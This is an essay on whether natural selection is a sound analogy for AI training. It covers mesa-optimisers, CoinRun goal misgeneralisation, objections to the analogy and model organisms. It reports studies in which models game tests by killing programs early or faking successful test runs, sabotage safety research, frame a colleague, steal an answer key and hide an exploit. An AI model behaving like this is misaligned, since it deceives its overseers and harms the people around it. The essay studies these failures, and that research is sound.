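Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but few people try to maximise the number of copies of their genes. They want food, sex, love and many other things, and often use contraception. By analogy, a developer who trains a system to score well may get a system that pursues something else that coincided with high scores during training.

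People had made this comparison since at least 2016, but the best-known version is in Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues' *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an *optimiser* if it searches through possible actions or plans for those that best meet an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Training is an optimiser, since it searches for network weights that score well. If the network it finds is also an optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues call it a *mesa-optimiser*. Its objective may differ from the one used in training.

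| In evolution | In AI training | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | The training procedure | Both favour what scores better, but training changes the network directly and selection changes only genes |
| Success in leaving descendants | The score or reward | Developers choose the score, but nobody chose the aim of evolution |
| A brain with desires of its own | A network with goals of its own | Not yet known in general |
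| Contraception and other novelties | Situations missing from training | Networks do meet such situations |

Hubinger and colleagues said in a footnote that they did not expect the comparison to survive "intense scrutiny", and called it an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof. The comparison shows that an optimising process can produce an optimiser with different aims, but not how often this happens. They also noted that selection must specify a brain indirectly, through DNA, which may favour a compact general method of search over many separate habits. Training sets each weight directly, so it lacks this pressure.

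Their main argument for expecting mesa-optimisers does not need evolution. Suppose that training has to prepare a network for N situations, each of which requires different behaviour. Training can supply P units of optimisation in total. It spends f(x) of them on building a search procedure that contributes x units in every situation, and divides the rest equally. Each situation then receives

(P − f(x))/N + x

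Let P, the total optimization power available in training, be 1,000 units. Suppose that building a search procedure uses 600 of them and adds 10 units in every situation, while the remaining power is divided equally among the situations. With 10 situations, each gets 50 units with the search and 100 without it. With 1,000 situations, each gets 10.4 units with the search and only 1 without it. In this model, varied tasks therefore favour networks that search. Hubinger and colleagues call it a toy model with many questionable assumptions, but a reader can judge those assumptions without knowing any biology.

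The formula doesn't indicate what the network would search for. "Risks from Learned Optimization" illustrates how a goal might go wrong with an imagined agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in a maze where every door is red. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the agent might go to the doors or to the red objects, since both habits would have earned the same reward in training.

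### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021; final version 2022) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this can happen. They used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved it to random places, the agent still crossed the level skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, because the agent's skill carries over to the new situation but the intended goal does not.

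An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it quite often. In a repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent did run straight past coins, and the small difference may only mean that it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall. They made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it each of the 114 times it got there, so it had apparently learned to move right. In another game, they trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time.

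Goal misgeneralisation became much rarer when training was varied by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the levels. Rohin Shah and colleagues reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that if the coin could be anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, the agent later found it wherever it was placed.

These experiments confirm the hypothesis that a system can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, but not that training resembles evolution. Langosco and colleagues used evolution as an illustration but said their work did not demonstrate mesa-optimisation. An agent can have a habit of moving right without searching through plans.

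There was also a more ordinary reason to expect the coin result. Neural networks often rely on any clue that goes with the right answer in training, so a network that has only seen cows in fields may fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Suppose the coin result was 90% likely if training resembles evolution in the relevant way, and also 90% likely if networks simply learn the easiest clue. Seeing the result then doesn't change the odds between the two explanations.

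### Whether learned cheating spreads

Unlike the CoinRun agent, which scores badly once the coin moves, a system that engages in *reward hacking* scores well, but in a way its developers did not intend. For example, it may end a program before the tests on it can run. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic reported that language models that learned to cheat like this on coding tasks also began to misbehave in other ways, sabotaging safety research and cooperating with malicious users in tests.

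Golechha, Black and Bloom later repeated the study at the UK AI Security Institute with openly available models (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). The models learned to cheat fairly reliably, but other misbehaviour varied a lot. In one test, a model working as a trading assistant can frame a human colleague so that the firm will expand its use of AI. Two training runs of the same small model, which differed only in their random starting point, did this 65% and 39% of the time. Most scores on other tests were much lower.

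In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) trained two large open models on a wider range of coding tasks without telling them about any hacks. One model learned to replace the program that ran its commands with a dummy that always reported success. The models also cheated on some unfamiliar tasks, but they scored about zero on MacDiarmid's tests for wider misbehaviour. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a set of tricks rather than a general disposition. A commenter added that several earlier attempts to produce wider misbehaviour had failed and gone unpublished, so the published studies may make it look more common than it is.

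Jose and Stastny (2026) found in *Shallow Beliefs* that the outcome depends on how training presents the cheating. They gave a model 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, and it became more misaligned as it learned to cheat. When they told it during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat but ended up about as well behaved as models that never learned to. They then tried to get the same effect in advance by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented this kind of cheating, called reward hacking, as useful. The model spoke well of reward hacking and defended this view in debate. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had not seen the documents, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment compared with their 0.25 to 0.36.

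The most severe behaviour came from a large model that Anthropic trained on 80 sets of tasks the company knew were hackable. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) report in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* that this model attacked outside systems in simulated security tests to steal an answer key, which it never did before this training. But it appeared aligned when there was no clear grader and misbehaving would earn no reward. They found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the task.

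This is almost the reverse of what happened to humans. People mostly ignore what natural selection favoured, but this model pursued a high score, which training had rewarded, and would do harm to get it. Its human counterpart would be someone who cared only about having as many descendants as possible. The experiment therefore supports the broad hypothesis that training can produce goals the developers did not intend, but the goal went wrong in a different way than in the analogy. Jose and Stastny's result has no counterpart in evolution either, since natural selection includes nothing like an instruction that a behaviour is acceptable just this once.

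### Pope's objections and the replies

Quintin Pope has argued that evolution is a poor guide to AI. His *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) is mainly about abilities. The "sharp left turn" is the idea that AI systems will suddenly become much more capable, as humans did, and that alignment will not keep up. Pope replies that animals learn a great deal during their lives, but almost all of it is lost when they die. Humans advanced quickly once culture let them pass on some of what they had learned. AI developers already keep what a network learns, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same sudden jump.

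Pope also objects to using evolution as an example of goal misgeneralisation. People in the Stone Age and people today grew up with different experiences, so they resemble two networks trained on different data. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, was a single network that learned in one setting and then acted in another.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, accepted that one could explain a particular jump in human abilities, but called it "quite a leap" to conclude that nobody should cite evolution even as an illustration. Jan Kulveit argued in *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* that Pope's account of evolutionary history was misleading. Other animals do pass on some of what they learn; young chimpanzees, for instance, learn to use tools by watching their mothers.

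The example of chimpanzees does little to weaken Pope's argument, because human culture preserves far more than theirs. But Mowshowitz is right that an illustration can be useful even if its cause will not recur. Pope's objections are strongest against using evolution to infer how likely a failure is, because that likelihood depends on the mechanism, and the mechanisms differ. They do not apply to the CoinRun experiments, which do not depend on evolution.

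### What the comparison with evolution can support

The comparison with evolution does worse on precision than on any other sign of a fruitful analogy. Jacob Cannell used it in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* to reach the opposite conclusion from Hubinger and colleagues. He argued that human intelligence has been an enormous success in evolutionary terms, since there are now billions of people. If intelligent species often lost interest in reproducing, he would expect to find the ruins of some that had died out.

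Kaj Sotala reached a similarly hopeful conclusion with a different argument in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. He argues that fitness only measures how strongly selection favours particular traits, such as sexual desire, and that people still have those traits. If the analogy holds, AI systems should be more likely to do what training selected them to do. Whether humans count as a failure of alignment depends on whether one looks at their population size, their desires or their use of contraception, and the analogy provides no basis for choosing among these.

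The hypothesis that came from the analogy does better, because it can fail a test. The CoinRun agent could have gone to the coin, and Yudelson and Ivanov looked for wider misbehaviour and did not find it. The hypothesis is also easy to separate from evolution, much as Laplace's formula for the speed of sound does not depend on caloric. The agent would still run past the coin if biologists turned out to have misunderstood natural selection.

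Without the analogy to evolution, there would be less reason to expect that AI systems' goals will *usually* go wrong. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue by Zack Davis, one character objects that developers routinely train networks for very specific tasks and get what they trained for. That is good evidence about familiar tasks, though CoinRun shows that there are exceptions. But none of these cases, including the single example from biology, establishes how often the goals of much more capable systems would go wrong. The analogy has therefore been more useful for suggesting experiments than as evidence about their results.

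### AI systems as model organisms

Biologists study flies and mice partly to learn about processes that also occur in people, and call such species *model organisms*. Alignment researchers use the same name for AI systems that they deliberately train to misbehave. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) released a language model that exploits flaws in how its answers are scored and hides that it does so. Researchers know its hidden objective, so they can check whether an auditing method finds it.

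This is a more material analogy than the one with evolution. A mouse shares organs and most of its genes with a human, and a misbehaving language model may share its design and much of its training with a future system. Golechha and colleagues want the model's training to resemble how a dangerous system could come about, because the results are then more likely to carry over to such a system. But they point out that alignment researchers, unlike biologists, don't have access to what they ultimately want to understand and don't know what it will look like.

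Biologists need that access. The antibody TGN1412 had seemed safe in monkeys, and its danger to people became clear only in a 2006 trial in London, when six volunteers became critically ill after taking a dose about 500 times smaller than the monkeys had received.

Alignment researchers can at least check whether a result carries over from one existing model to another. Anthropic's finding about reward hacking carried over only partly to the models Golechha and colleagues used. If a result does not hold reliably for two language models from the same period, there is less reason to expect it to hold for a very different future system.

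### Missing systems and costly mistakes

Bohr could check his theory against measurements of hydrogen, but nobody can measure an AI system that has not been built. This shortage of direct evidence is a reason to trust alignment analogies less than Bohr's, but also a reason to use them.

Developers can also change the system the analogy is about, much as engineers built circuits to fit McCulloch and Pitts's idealised neurons. Developers who take a warning seriously may make it false, for instance by moving the coin around during training. If future systems turn out to have the goals their developers intended, the comparison with evolution may still have been useful.

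Existing systems are also getting closer to the ones that worry researchers. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues were certain that existing systems did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic (2026) was using simulations to look for serious misconduct in more than a dozen leading models from six developers. Such tests do not show whether a model is a mesa-optimiser, but they give researchers behaviour to compare with their predictions.

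A misleading analogy could also do more harm in alignment than it did in physics. Physicists lost some years of work to Kelvin's vortex atom. If developers release a dangerous system because they concluded from an analogy that it was safe, they may not be able to undo the damage. Even in the invented example of adapting the liquid-drop model, the work was worth doing only if being misled would set researchers back less than 40 months.

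High stakes are therefore a reason to be careful about what depends on an analogy, but not necessarily a reason to stop working on it, since they also make a good result more valuable. An analogy that only suggests an experiment can do little harm, but it becomes dangerous when people use it in place of a test. Even tests can miss a great deal. After its models caused cybersecurity incidents in 2026, Anthropic said that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment this severe.

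A mistaken warning usually does less harm than mistaken reassurance, but it can still lead people to look for the wrong danger. Auditors who relied on the analogy with evolution might look mainly for a system with lasting goals of its own. They could easily overlook the model that Qi and colleagues trained, which seemed to be optimizing only for a high score on its current task.
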